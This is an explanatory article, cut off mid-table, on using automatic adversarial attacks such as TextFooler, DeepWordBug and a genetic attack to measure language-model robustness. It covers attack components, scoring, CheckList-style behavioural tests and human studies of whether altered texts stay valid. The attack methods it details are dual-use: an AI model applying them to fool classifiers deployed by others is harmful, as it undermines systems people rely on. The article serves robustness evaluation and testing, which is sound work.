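# Using automatic adversarial attacks to measure the robustness of language models: what to test, how to generate the tests and how to score them

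## How an attack on a text classifier becomes a test of the model

An adversarial attack on a language model is a procedure that alters a text until the model gives a wrong answer, without changing what the right answer is. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) developed such attacks to find out whether models could be fooled, and then to build models that were harder to fool. The same attacks can also measure robustness, which is a model's ability to keep answering correctly when its input changes in ways that should not affect the answer. Someone preparing to put a model into use can run attacks against it and record which alterations it withstands.

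The idea of adversarial attacks came from image recognition. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that small changes to a picture's pixels usually made an image classifier err without changing human judgement. Zhang and colleagues name Jia and Liang as the first to attack deep neural networks for text. Text is harder to attack this way because, while changes to pixels can be too small to see, any edit to a sentence is visible and some edits change its meaning. A text attack therefore needs a rule about which edits are acceptable, and much of the difficulty in measuring robustness comes from that rule.

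*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of the same name, gives an example of an attack on a sentiment classifier, a model that labels a text as positive or negative. The classifier, based on Google's language model BERT, labelled the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. An attack algorithm called TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", and the classifier labelled the new sentence negative with 100% confidence, although hardly any reader would take it for a complaint. The altered sentence is an adversarial sample, the classifier is the evaluated model, and TextFooler is the generator, the algorithm that produces the altered texts.

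### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues split any attack on a text classifier into a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. A later survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues uses the same division.

The goal function defines when an attack has succeeded. For a classifier, the goal is usually "untargeted", meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which amounts to the same thing when there are only two labels. The goal function also provides a score that guides the search. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This score is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 for the original sentence about the actor and close to 1 for the "spotless" version. With two labels, the attack has succeeded once the score passes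 0.5.

The transformation proposes edits without checking whether they are any good. TextFooler looks up each word in a word embedding, a table that gives related words similar lists of numbers, and proposes the word's nearest neighbours as substitutes. For "perfect", these might include "spotless", "flawless" and "ideal". Another attack might swap two letters and propose "pefrect".

The constraints do that job in place of a human judge. TextFooler's constraints limit the distance between the old word and the new one in the embedding, require the same part of speech, and use a separate model to score how similar the two whole sentences are. TextAttack's version also leaves stopwords (very common words such as "by" and "the") unchanged. "Spotless" passes the part-of-speech check because it is an adjective like "perfect", while the noun "perfection" would fail. *From Adversarial Arms Race to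 Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls an altered text valid if it keeps the original label and the meaning of the part of the text that determines the label. In the example that part is "perfect", the word that the attack replaced, and a similarity score can only approximate a reader's judgement of the swap.

The search method determines which of the permitted edits to try, and in what order. Trying every combination is rarely possible. Yoo and colleagues calculate that a text of W words, each with T possible substitutes, has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. The sentence about the actor has three words that TextFooler may change. With ten substitutes for each, there would be 1,330 altered versions, and with twenty changeable words there would be about 7 × 10^20.

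TextFooler gets around this by ranking the words first. It removes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls, a quantity known as word importance:

importance of w = confidence on the full text − confidence on the text without w

Suppose the model's confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.60 without "perfect" and to 0.97 without "actor". The importances are then 0.39 and 0.02, so the search starts with "perfect". It tries the permitted substitutes for that word, keeps the one that lowers confidence the most, and moves on to the next word only if the label hasn't flipped. The number of queries to the model grows in proportion to the length of the text. For a greedy search that reconsiders every position after each swap, it grows with the square of the length.

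Changing any one of the four parts can change the result while the model stays the same. Yoo and colleagues attacked one BERT classifier on 500 film reviews, using the same greedy search each time. The attack succeeded on 20.6% of the reviews when the substitutes came from a word embedding, on 59.4% when they came from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and on 78.6% when they came from HowNet, another database of word meanings. The similarity checks also differed somewhat between the three. TextAttack's current documentation advises users not to compare its ready-made attacks as they stand, since a higher success rate may reflect looser constraints rather than a better search. The same caution applies to treating the success rate as a fact about the model.

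### What the generator may use, and how to keep score

TextFooler needs the model's confidence scores to rank words. The access setting specifies how much information about the model a generator may use, and it can be rule-based, score-based or gradient-based. A rule-based generator uses no information from the model. It might make random typing errors or take synonyms from a dictionary. A score-based generator, such as TextFooler, uses the model's confidence scores. A gradient-based generator uses the gradients, which indicate how the model's error would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. HotFlip, one of the attacks in TextAttack, uses gradients to choose substitute words. Many papers instead distinguish "black-box" attacks, which have no access to the model's internals, from "white-box" attacks, which do. THUNLP's *RobTest*, the toolkit that accompanies the paper by Chen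 and colleagues, describes its rule-based mode as one that obtains the model's labels. This is consistent with the definition here because the tester needs the labels only to score the test, after the generator has produced it.

The five sentences below and their results are invented to illustrate the scores. Each sentence has four altered versions, and the table shows whether the model's answer to each text was right.

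| Invented sentence | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. | right | right | right | right | right |
| The plot drags badly. | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| I would happily watch it again. | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| A dull script wastes a fine cast. | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Not half as bad as I feared. | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

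Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the model classifies correctly, here 4 out of 5, or 80%.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the model misclassifies at least one altered version. The last of the five sentences does not count as attacked because the model already misclassifies the original. Of the other four, three have at least one altered version that the model misclassifies, so the rate is 75%.

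The average-case score is the share of each text's versions that the model classifies correctly, averaged over all texts. The five texts have shares of 100%, 75%, 50%, 0% and 25%, which average 50%. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the model classifies every version correctly. Only the first of the five texts qualifies, so the score is 20%.

So the same set of answers from one model scores 80%, 50% or 20%, depending on what is measured. The second and fourth sentences count the same in the worst-case score, although the model got three versions of one right and none of the other. Adding a fifth version of each sentence could lower the worst-case score but not raise it, while the average could move either way. An attack that stops at its first success, as TextFooler does, can't be used to calculate the average because it doesn't test the remaining versions.

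Success rates are also hard to compare unless the denominator is given, because papers divide by different numbers. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reports a run of DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces typing errors, on 200 film reviews. The model classified 157 of them correctly before the attack, and the attack succeeded on 128 of those, a success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%. The remaining 29 reviews give an "accuracy under attack" of 29/200, or 14.5%. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models of graph data that draws on TextAttack's word-level attacks, also counts only the cases that the model got right before the attack. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) instead divides by the whole test set, which would make the DeepWordBug success rate 128/200, or 64%.

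### Two purposes for the same tools

Yoo and colleagues asked which search algorithm researchers should use to attack text models. They found that beam search, which keeps several promising versions of a text at each step, and particle swarm optimisation, which evolves a population of versions, fooled models most often. The swarm method needed on average about six times as many queries as beam search for a success rate only 1.2% higher. Attack research like this holds the models fixed and compares the algorithms. Similar comparisons continue outside text. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks by how close they come to the best possible attack.

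Chen and colleagues call this tradition "algorithm-centric" and contrast it with "model-centric" evaluation, which measures what one particular model can withstand. Both may use the same software, but they differ in what the tester holds fixed and what the final number is meant to describe. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, had already argued that the reason for a study should determine its method. For example, testing a spam filter against an adversary with no direct access to it requires a different method from testing the worst case for a self-driving car's vision system. For text, *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) distinguished four roles for adversarial samples and argued for a separate evaluation procedure for each.

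The owner of a model may learn little about it from a table that compares attacks, as results in the TextAttack paper show. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text in sequence, to classify film reviews. Its accuracy was 77.30% on unaltered reviews, 2.23% under TextFooler, 23.46% under DeepWordBug, which relies on typing errors, 25.51% under a BERT-based word-substitution attack, 59.01% under a second typing-error attack and 64.57% under HotFlip. TextFooler was clearly the strongest attack, but the results are very hard to interpret as a description of the LSTM. Even between the two typing-error attacks, accuracy differs by more than 35 points. Those attacks also differ in how they search and in what they are allowed to change, so the gap is weak evidence of how the model copes with bad typing.

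The 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues finds three faults in earlier robustness evaluations. The first is narrow coverage. Testers would pick one attack, often by intuition, or one fixed dataset of difficult examples, and either choice tests only a few of the abilities a model needs. When Morris and colleagues trained the LSTM on samples from TextFooler, its accuracy under that attack rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy under the second typing-error attack fell from 59.01% to 52.60%, and clean accuracy dropped to 61.85%. A tester who ran only TextFooler would have recorded a large gain in robustness. Narrow testing has continued since the 2023 paper. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests a new defence with three established attacks at TextAttack's default settings, and cites a dozen or so papers to support that choice. *Auto-ART* (2026) makes a similar criticism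 of machine learning in general, where many evaluations measure the size of a change in only one way, although real adversaries combine several kinds of change.

The second fault is that testers took their settings and metrics from research that pits attacks against defences. Most attacks assume access only to the model's confidence scores. Chen and colleagues grant that this is reasonable for very large models, where computing gradients takes a lot of computing power, but point out that people who test a model in practice mostly have full access to it. The metric also reflects an attacker's goal, since it measures whether at least one altered version fools the model. Strong attacks can push almost any model's score close to zero, so the metric no longer separates better models from worse ones.

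The third fault is that earlier toolkits filtered out invalid samples with a single threshold, typically on sentence similarity, whatever the kind of change. Chen and colleagues give the example of a favourable review with two typing errors, "chancs" and "takke". A filter for similarity or fluency may well reject it, although people make such errors and any reader still understands the sentence. BERT-Attack, a word-substitution attack, changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way" in the same review and counted the resulting negative label as a success, even though that label was correct for the new sentence. When Chen and colleagues had annotators judge the output of three typical attacks, only 25.5% of the samples from context-based word substitution were valid, 20.0% of those from synonym substitution and 31.5% of those from typing errors. A robustness score based on such samples often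 penalises the model for correctly labelling text whose meaning has changed.

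## CheckList: organising tests by what a model should be able to do

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had already addressed narrow coverage, the first of those three faults. It introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing a language model one ability at a time, and won the Best Overall Paper award at ACL 2020, a leading NLP conference. Ribeiro and colleagues criticised the usual practice of reporting accuracy on examples held back from the training data. Those examples tend to share the training data's biases, so accuracy on them can overstate how well a model will do in use. A single percentage also gives a developer little idea of what to fix.

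CheckList adapts behavioural testing, a software engineering method that checks a program's outputs without looking at its code. It arranges tests in a table whose rows are capabilities, the things a model should be able to do with language. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typing errors and irrelevant additions, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. They offer the list as a starting point and expect testers to add capabilities that matter for their own task.

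The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels that check one behaviour. An invariance test changes a text in a way that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline, and the model fails if its answer changes. A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect on the answer is known in advance. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

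Invariance and directional tests compare two answers from the same model, so they work on unlabelled texts. However, a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice. Only the invariance column measures robustness in the strict sense, and its tests fall in several rows. Swapping cities belongs to named entities, while swapping letters belongs to the row that CheckList itself calls robustness.

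### From a template to a failure rate

To fill the table's cell for minimum functionality tests of negation, for example, a tester writes a template with gaps, such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.", and a list of words for each gap. If the lists contain two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two positive verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service"), the software generates all 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, from "I didn't love the food." to "I can't say I like the service." The correct label for all of them is negative. The failure rate is the share of sentences the model labels otherwise, so a model that labels nine of the twelve positive or neutral has a failure rate of 75%. With longer lists, Ribeiro and colleagues measured a failure rate of 76.4% for Google's commercial sentiment service.

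To lengthen the lists, the tester can leave a gap in a sentence such as "I really ___ the flight" and use RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, to generate words that fill it. The results include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester then sorts the words into positive, negative and neutral lists for use in other tests.

In invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues record a failure only if the predicted label changes and the model's probability moves by more than 0.1. Without this threshold, a text close to the boundary between two labels could fail because of a negligible shift in probability.

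### Failures in commercial and research models

In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment analysis services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table shows some of the failure rates, in per cent.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
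| Add a random link or user name | invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Change a location | invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | min. functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | min. functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
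| Short neutral sentences | min. functionality | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

The last row is not a fair test of the two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, because their training data had only positive and negative labels. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds. On almost all tests that don't depend on neutral answers, BERT and RoBERTa did better than all three commercial services, even though the companies advertised their services for social media and the research models were trained on film reviews.

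The negation results are the best argument for separate tests. About 18% of the validation sentences in the film-review dataset contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of these correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. But when neutral words separated the negation from the positive word, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. Accuracy on the dataset's negated sentences would not have revealed this problem.

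CheckList also exposed a gender bias in a larger BERT model that answers questions about a passage. Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, the model wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman in only 3.2%. The pattern reversed when "secretary" replaced "doctor".

### Does the table help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried the method with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, which already had its own benchmarks for negation and emojis. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20. The tests covered things that Ribeiro and colleagues had not considered, such as sentiment inside a hashtag ("#IHateYou"), and revealed many bugs that were new to the team. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how many bugs there were, and they helped with the programming,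 so the session is mainly evidence that experienced testers found the table useful.

In a second, more controlled study, eighteen people with NLP experience spent two hours testing a BERT model that judges whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. One group of six had no guidance, another received the list of capabilities, and the third received the list and the template tools. Participants wrote only minimum functionality tests and rated the severity of each bug from 1 to 5. The averages per person were as follows.

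| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in serious bugs found came with the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the number of cases in each test by about forty but added less than one serious bug per person, which is too small a difference to mean much with six people in a group. Participants rated the severity of the bugs themselves, but a new rater who had written no tests arrived at nearly the same totals. On this evidence, a tester who has to choose between adding more kinds of test and adding more examples of each should start with more kinds.

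### Two wider toolkits

Testing software grew quickly after CheckList. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) objected that each tool tied its users to one way of testing. CheckList could write examples from templates but could not run attacks, while TextAttack was built for attacks. The Robustness Gym toolkit combines four methods: selecting subpopulations (parts of an existing dataset, such as reviews under 50 words), applying transformations such as synonym swaps, loading separate evaluation sets, and running adversarial attacks.

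They tried it in a three-hour session with a member of the team responsible for Salesforce's sentiment system. The team's main worry was bias towards identity groups, but performance held up on texts containing any of nine identity-related words. It was up to 18% worse on some topics, however, and fell by 6% under simulated typing errors and paraphrases and by 5% on an outside dataset. Of 172 subpopulations, 12 showed a marked drop. The session included no adversarial attacks, so it didn't test the part of the toolkit that searches for a model's weak points.

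Goel and colleagues also used subpopulations to test entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to the right Wikipedia entry. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", the first name is a car maker and the second a city. Bootleg, an academic system, beat Microsoft's service, the best commercial one, by 12 points on Wikipedia sentences, and every system did worse on rare entities. On a second dataset, a simple rule that always picks the most popular entry beat all the commercial systems by 1.7 points. Microsoft's service scored 66.0% on sentences where all the names were capitalised and 35.7% where none were.

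For summarisation, the toolkit compared seven models on news articles. All did worst where the reference summary left out most of the article. When the important material came late in the article rather than early, models that copy whole sentences scored at least nine points lower, while PEGASUS, which writes its own wording, scored 5.9 points lower. Very different models did badly on the same articles, which may be due as much to the scoring method, which counts words shared with the reference summary, as to the models. These comparisons use unedited texts, so there is no risk that an edit makes a label wrong. But articles whose key facts come late may also differ from others in other ways, and the comparison can't separate those effects as a controlled edit can.

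*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the edits and provides 20 general transformations and 60 task-specific ones. Many are based on branches of linguistics. Changes of tense and contractions come from morphology, synonyms and antonyms from semantic relations, and extra adverbs and clauses from syntax. The edits based on pragmatics, the study of meaning in context, break the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, for instance by appending irrelevant text.

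The task-specific edits often did the most damage. In tests of ten models that find names in text, writing out acronyms in full lowered the average F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, from 91.1 to 65.1, while joining sentences together lowered it only to 89.5. Some of the largest drops are harder to interpret as failures of robustness. For example, when the question is how a reviewer feels about the burgers, one transformation turns "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" into "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries". It lowered average accuracy from 86.8% to 31.2%. This edit changes the right answer, so in CheckList's terms it is a directional test, which measures whether a model responds to the words that matter rather than whether it withstands irrelevant changes.

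Gui and colleagues also paid people to rate about 50,000 original and altered texts for plausibility and grammar on a scale from 1 to 5. In restaurant and laptop reviews, simulated scanning errors lowered the grammar score from 4.15 to 3.12 but plausibility only from 4.12 to 4.03. Neither these ratings nor the toolkit's automatic similarity scores measure whether the original label still holds, so a high score doesn't establish that a sample is valid.

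### Choosing and combining tests

A developer learns much more from a failure rate for negation than from TextFooler's success rate, because the failure rate identifies something to repair. However, somebody has to think of the test first. The Microsoft team already had a benchmark for negation, yet reported that it tested negation much more thoroughly with CheckList. Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one. The commercial services all passed simple fairness checks such as "I am a black woman", but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that the services were not biased enough to fail those checks.

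Most of these tests also change the text without regard to the model. CheckList's typing test swaps a pair of letters, and the five sentiment models failed it between 3.8% and 10.4% of the time. DeepWordBug, which looks for the words where an error will do the most harm and may alter several of them, succeeded on 81.5% of the reviews it attacked in TextAttack's example run. The models and texts differ, so the comparison is only rough, but the first test represents ordinary careless typing and the second a deliberate attack. Ribeiro and colleagues say that CheckList cannot assess worst-case security.

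Combining the results is harder still. The RoBERTa model for Quora questions failed 96.8% of the pairs that contrast "is" with "used to be", 34.4% of those that contrast eating before and after 10pm, and none of those that contrast life before and after becoming, say, an agent. All three tests belong to the row for the order of events. Their average failure rate is 43.7%, but two more tests as easy as the third would lower it to 26.2% without any change in the model. A capability's score therefore depends on which templates the tester writes, and CheckList has no rule for weighting them.

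More transformations make the choice harder. TextFlint's 20 general ones form 190 pairs, and the effects of a pair don't add up. On average, unfamiliar names lower the F1 of the models that find names by 26.7 points and spelling errors lower it by 13.6, while the two together lower it by 32.2. Goel and colleagues call the tester's problem a "paradox of choice". They advise choosing by task, purpose, budget and earlier results, and moving from easy tests to hard ones and from broad groups of texts to narrow ones, though they stress that no single procedure will do. RobTest later used a fixed list of eight kinds of change.

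### Tests written by language models

Researchers have since tried hardest to automate writing the tests. Li, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, group similar texts and then prompt a language model to write minimum functionality tests for each group. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) uses language models to generate 100,000 sentences per task, isolates a difficult subset, and leaves people to work out what the failures have in common.

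In *AutoTestForge*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) have language models such as GPT-4 write the templates. They estimate that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates covering one or two capabilities. CheckList's software fills in the blanks, and five existing classifiers then label each sentence. The method drops sentences that all five label as intended, because they are too easy. If at least half of the classifiers give a different label from the intended one, a language model rewrites the sentence. The method then adds synonyms, identity terms, typing errors and attacks from TextAttack.

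The resulting tests had an average failure rate of 30.9% on sentiment, against 16.0% for CheckList's. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because discarding easy sentences raises the failure rate by itself. Two of the four sentiment classifiers under test were also on the voting panel, so both had labelled every discarded sentence as intended. A fairer comparison is between templates written by people and templates written entirely by language models within the same system. Their failure rates were 32.1% and 31.5%, which suggests that automation saves labour but doesn't make the templates better at exposing failures. Automation can also change a sentence's meaning so that its label no longer fits. Xing and colleagues give the example of "delicious food" becoming "acceptable food", and try to limit such changes with a score from RoBERTa, whereas FLUKE, another framework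 that uses a language model to write variations, has people check them.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) also does without the list of capabilities. One model proposes open-ended tasks for another model or for itself, and the system scores the answers automatically. In surveys, people largely agreed with the scores. The method found thousands of capabilities, as well as unexpected failures. Testers don't have to think of every test themselves, but if each model receives different tasks, the models' failure rates can't be compared as they can with CheckList's fixed sets of tests.

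## TextFooler re-examined: how many successful attacks were valid

A CheckList template comes with its label, because whoever writes "I didn't love the {THING}" knows that every sentence it produces is negative. An attack's success rate, by contrast, assumes that the old label still fits the altered text. The attack relies on automatic constraints alone to preserve the label, and they don't guarantee it. Several research groups have asked people to read what TextFooler and similar attacks produce, and their answers change how TextFooler's success rates should be interpreted.

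### Two ways to search for substitutes

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who sees only a model's labels and confidence scores. One film review they used reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." After TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", an LSTM classified the review differently.

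The search begins by ranking the words by importance. If deleting a word is enough to flip the label, the formula has a second term:

importance = fall in confidence in the correct label + rise in confidence in the new label

Suppose removing "contrived" lowers the model's confidence in "negative" from 0.80 to 0.30 and raises its confidence in "positive" from 0.20 to 0.70. The word's importance is then 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, which puts it near the top of the ranking.

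For each word it tries to replace, TextFooler considers up to 50 of the nearest words in an embedding built to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It measures nearness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two words' vectors point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues give a minimum of 0.7, though later studies of the attack report 0.5. After the part-of-speech check, TextFooler scores each new sentence's similarity to the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. If several of the remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar.

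TextFooler reduced a BERT model's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so the word ranking accounts for much of the attack's strength.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of 60 versions of a review, each with one word swapped. For each swap, the algorithm picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and takes up to eight of those neighbours. A language model selects the four that best fit the context, and the algorithm uses the one that moves the evaluated model furthest towards the wrong label.

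To create the next generation, the algorithm randomly draws pairs of versions, favoring the more successful ones, and builds a child from each pair by taking each word at random from one parent or the other. A child might inherit "horrific" in place of "terrible" from one parent and "youngsters" in place of "kids" from the other. The algorithm then makes one further swap in each child and carries over the best version so far unchanged. The attack fails if no version flips the label within 20 generations, or if it would have to change more than 20% of a review's words.

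By the published figures, TextFooler was a stronger attack than the earlier genetic attack. Jin and colleagues reported that, against an LSTM on IMDB film reviews, TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of reviews and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. On SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler's success rate was 95.8% and the genetic attack's was 70.0%.

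### Four constraints on an altered text

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers had no shared definition of a successful attack, which made comparisons between attacks hard to interpret. They grouped the possible requirements for an altered text into four constraints and illustrated each with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

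| Constraint | Requirement | Altered line that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | the meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | the change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | the two texts share most of their characters | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | a reader would not suspect an alteration | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

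Not every attack has to meet all four constraints. Attacks that use typing errors don't have to be grammatical, and attacks that paraphrase a whole sentence have no limit on overlap. Synonym attacks such as TextFooler and the genetic attack are meant to satisfy all four, but often don't. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which breaks the semantics constraint. "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick", and "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction".

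### Asking readers whether the meaning survived

The teams that designed the two attacks had already asked people to check the altered reviews, and the results were reassuring. Two judges labelled 100 of TextFooler's altered film reviews for Jin and colleagues, and 92% of the labels agreed with those for the originals. Twenty volunteers labelled altered reviews for Alzantot and colleagues, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how much each altered review differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues took this as a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale.

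Morris and colleagues suspected that asking people whether passages were "similar" had inflated the attacks' ratings, since two long passages that differ in a few words look alike even if one of those words reverses the meaning. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, 100 successful samples for each attack and dataset, beside the originals and with the differences highlighted. Ten workers per sample rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's samples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

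LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's samples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people seldom make. Across 3,115 samples, cases of "a" before a plural noun rose from 20 to 294, and wrong verb forms after words like "can't" rose from 25 to 328.

To test non-suspicion, Morris and colleagues mixed real film reviews with TextFooler's versions and asked workers which ones a computer had altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, they judged altered reviews 1,000 times and mistook them for real ones 430 times.

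### Stricter thresholds and fewer successes

Morris and colleagues then used human judgement to set the constraints. Workers rated whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and the researchers used these ratings to raise the minimum word similarity to 0.9. They then generated samples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had ten workers rate each of 100 samples per threshold. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The sentence-similarity scores come from a BERT-based encoder, so they aren't on the same scale as TextFooler's own threshold. The researchers also used LanguageTool to reject any swap that added a grammatical error.

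The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses the same search method as TextFooler. The table gives both attacks' success rates against BERT models and the workers' average ratings for meaning.

| Dataset | TextFooler: success | TFAdjusted: success | TextFooler: meaning | TFAdjusted: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
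| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, against the same models. The word threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised TFAdjusted's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised the rate to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

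Many of the attacks that no longer succeed under the stricter constraints had not exposed errors by the model. Morris and colleagues print ten attempts chosen at random. In one, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT switched from negative to positive. In another, a story "powerful enough" to keep the screen sizzling became "pompous enough", and BERT switched to negative. Both new labels are at least defensible. Other errors remain under the stricter constraints. BERT labelled a review that began "Skip the film" negative, but switched to positive when TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films".

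Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Their results support a weaker claim, because a low success rate can mean either that the model withstood the swaps or that the constraints left the attack very few to try. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler's search made an average of 77.0 queries per review under its own constraints and 27.1 under the stricter ones. These reviews average about 20 words, and ranking the words can take one query per word, so the search probably had only a handful of substitutes to try under the stricter constraints. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that the stricter thresholds also reject some swaps that readers would accept.

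Tuning the thresholds can't remove every mistake, because the similarity score comes from a model that can also be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from SNLI. The first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side, and the second, "Two men are sitting down", follows from it. Changing the second to "Two women are standing down" makes it contradict the first, and the model under attack correctly predicted a contradiction. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored the similarity of the two versions at 0.93, so an attack with a lower threshold would have counted the correct prediction as an error.

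Morris attacked the similarity models directly by swapping in antonyms, and succeeded less than half as often as ordinary attacks on classifiers did. He takes this to suggest that most adversarial samples may reveal real errors in the classifier, but an antonym attack had to change at least three words, which made it harder to succeed. A later paper, *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2023), is less favourable to the filters. It reports that four common ways of choosing substitutes produce a large fraction of invalid ones, and that the usual constraints are "highly insufficient" for catching them. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends setting thresholds from human ratings.

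### Comparing the searches under equal constraints

TextFooler and the genetic attack differ in both search and constraints, so their published success rates can't show which search is better. For example, according to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler accepted substitute words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. Morris and colleagues therefore ran each search under the same two sets of constraints, against one BERT model and 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

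| | Success, TextFooler's constraints | Success, stricter constraints | Queries per review, TextFooler's constraints | Queries per review, stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
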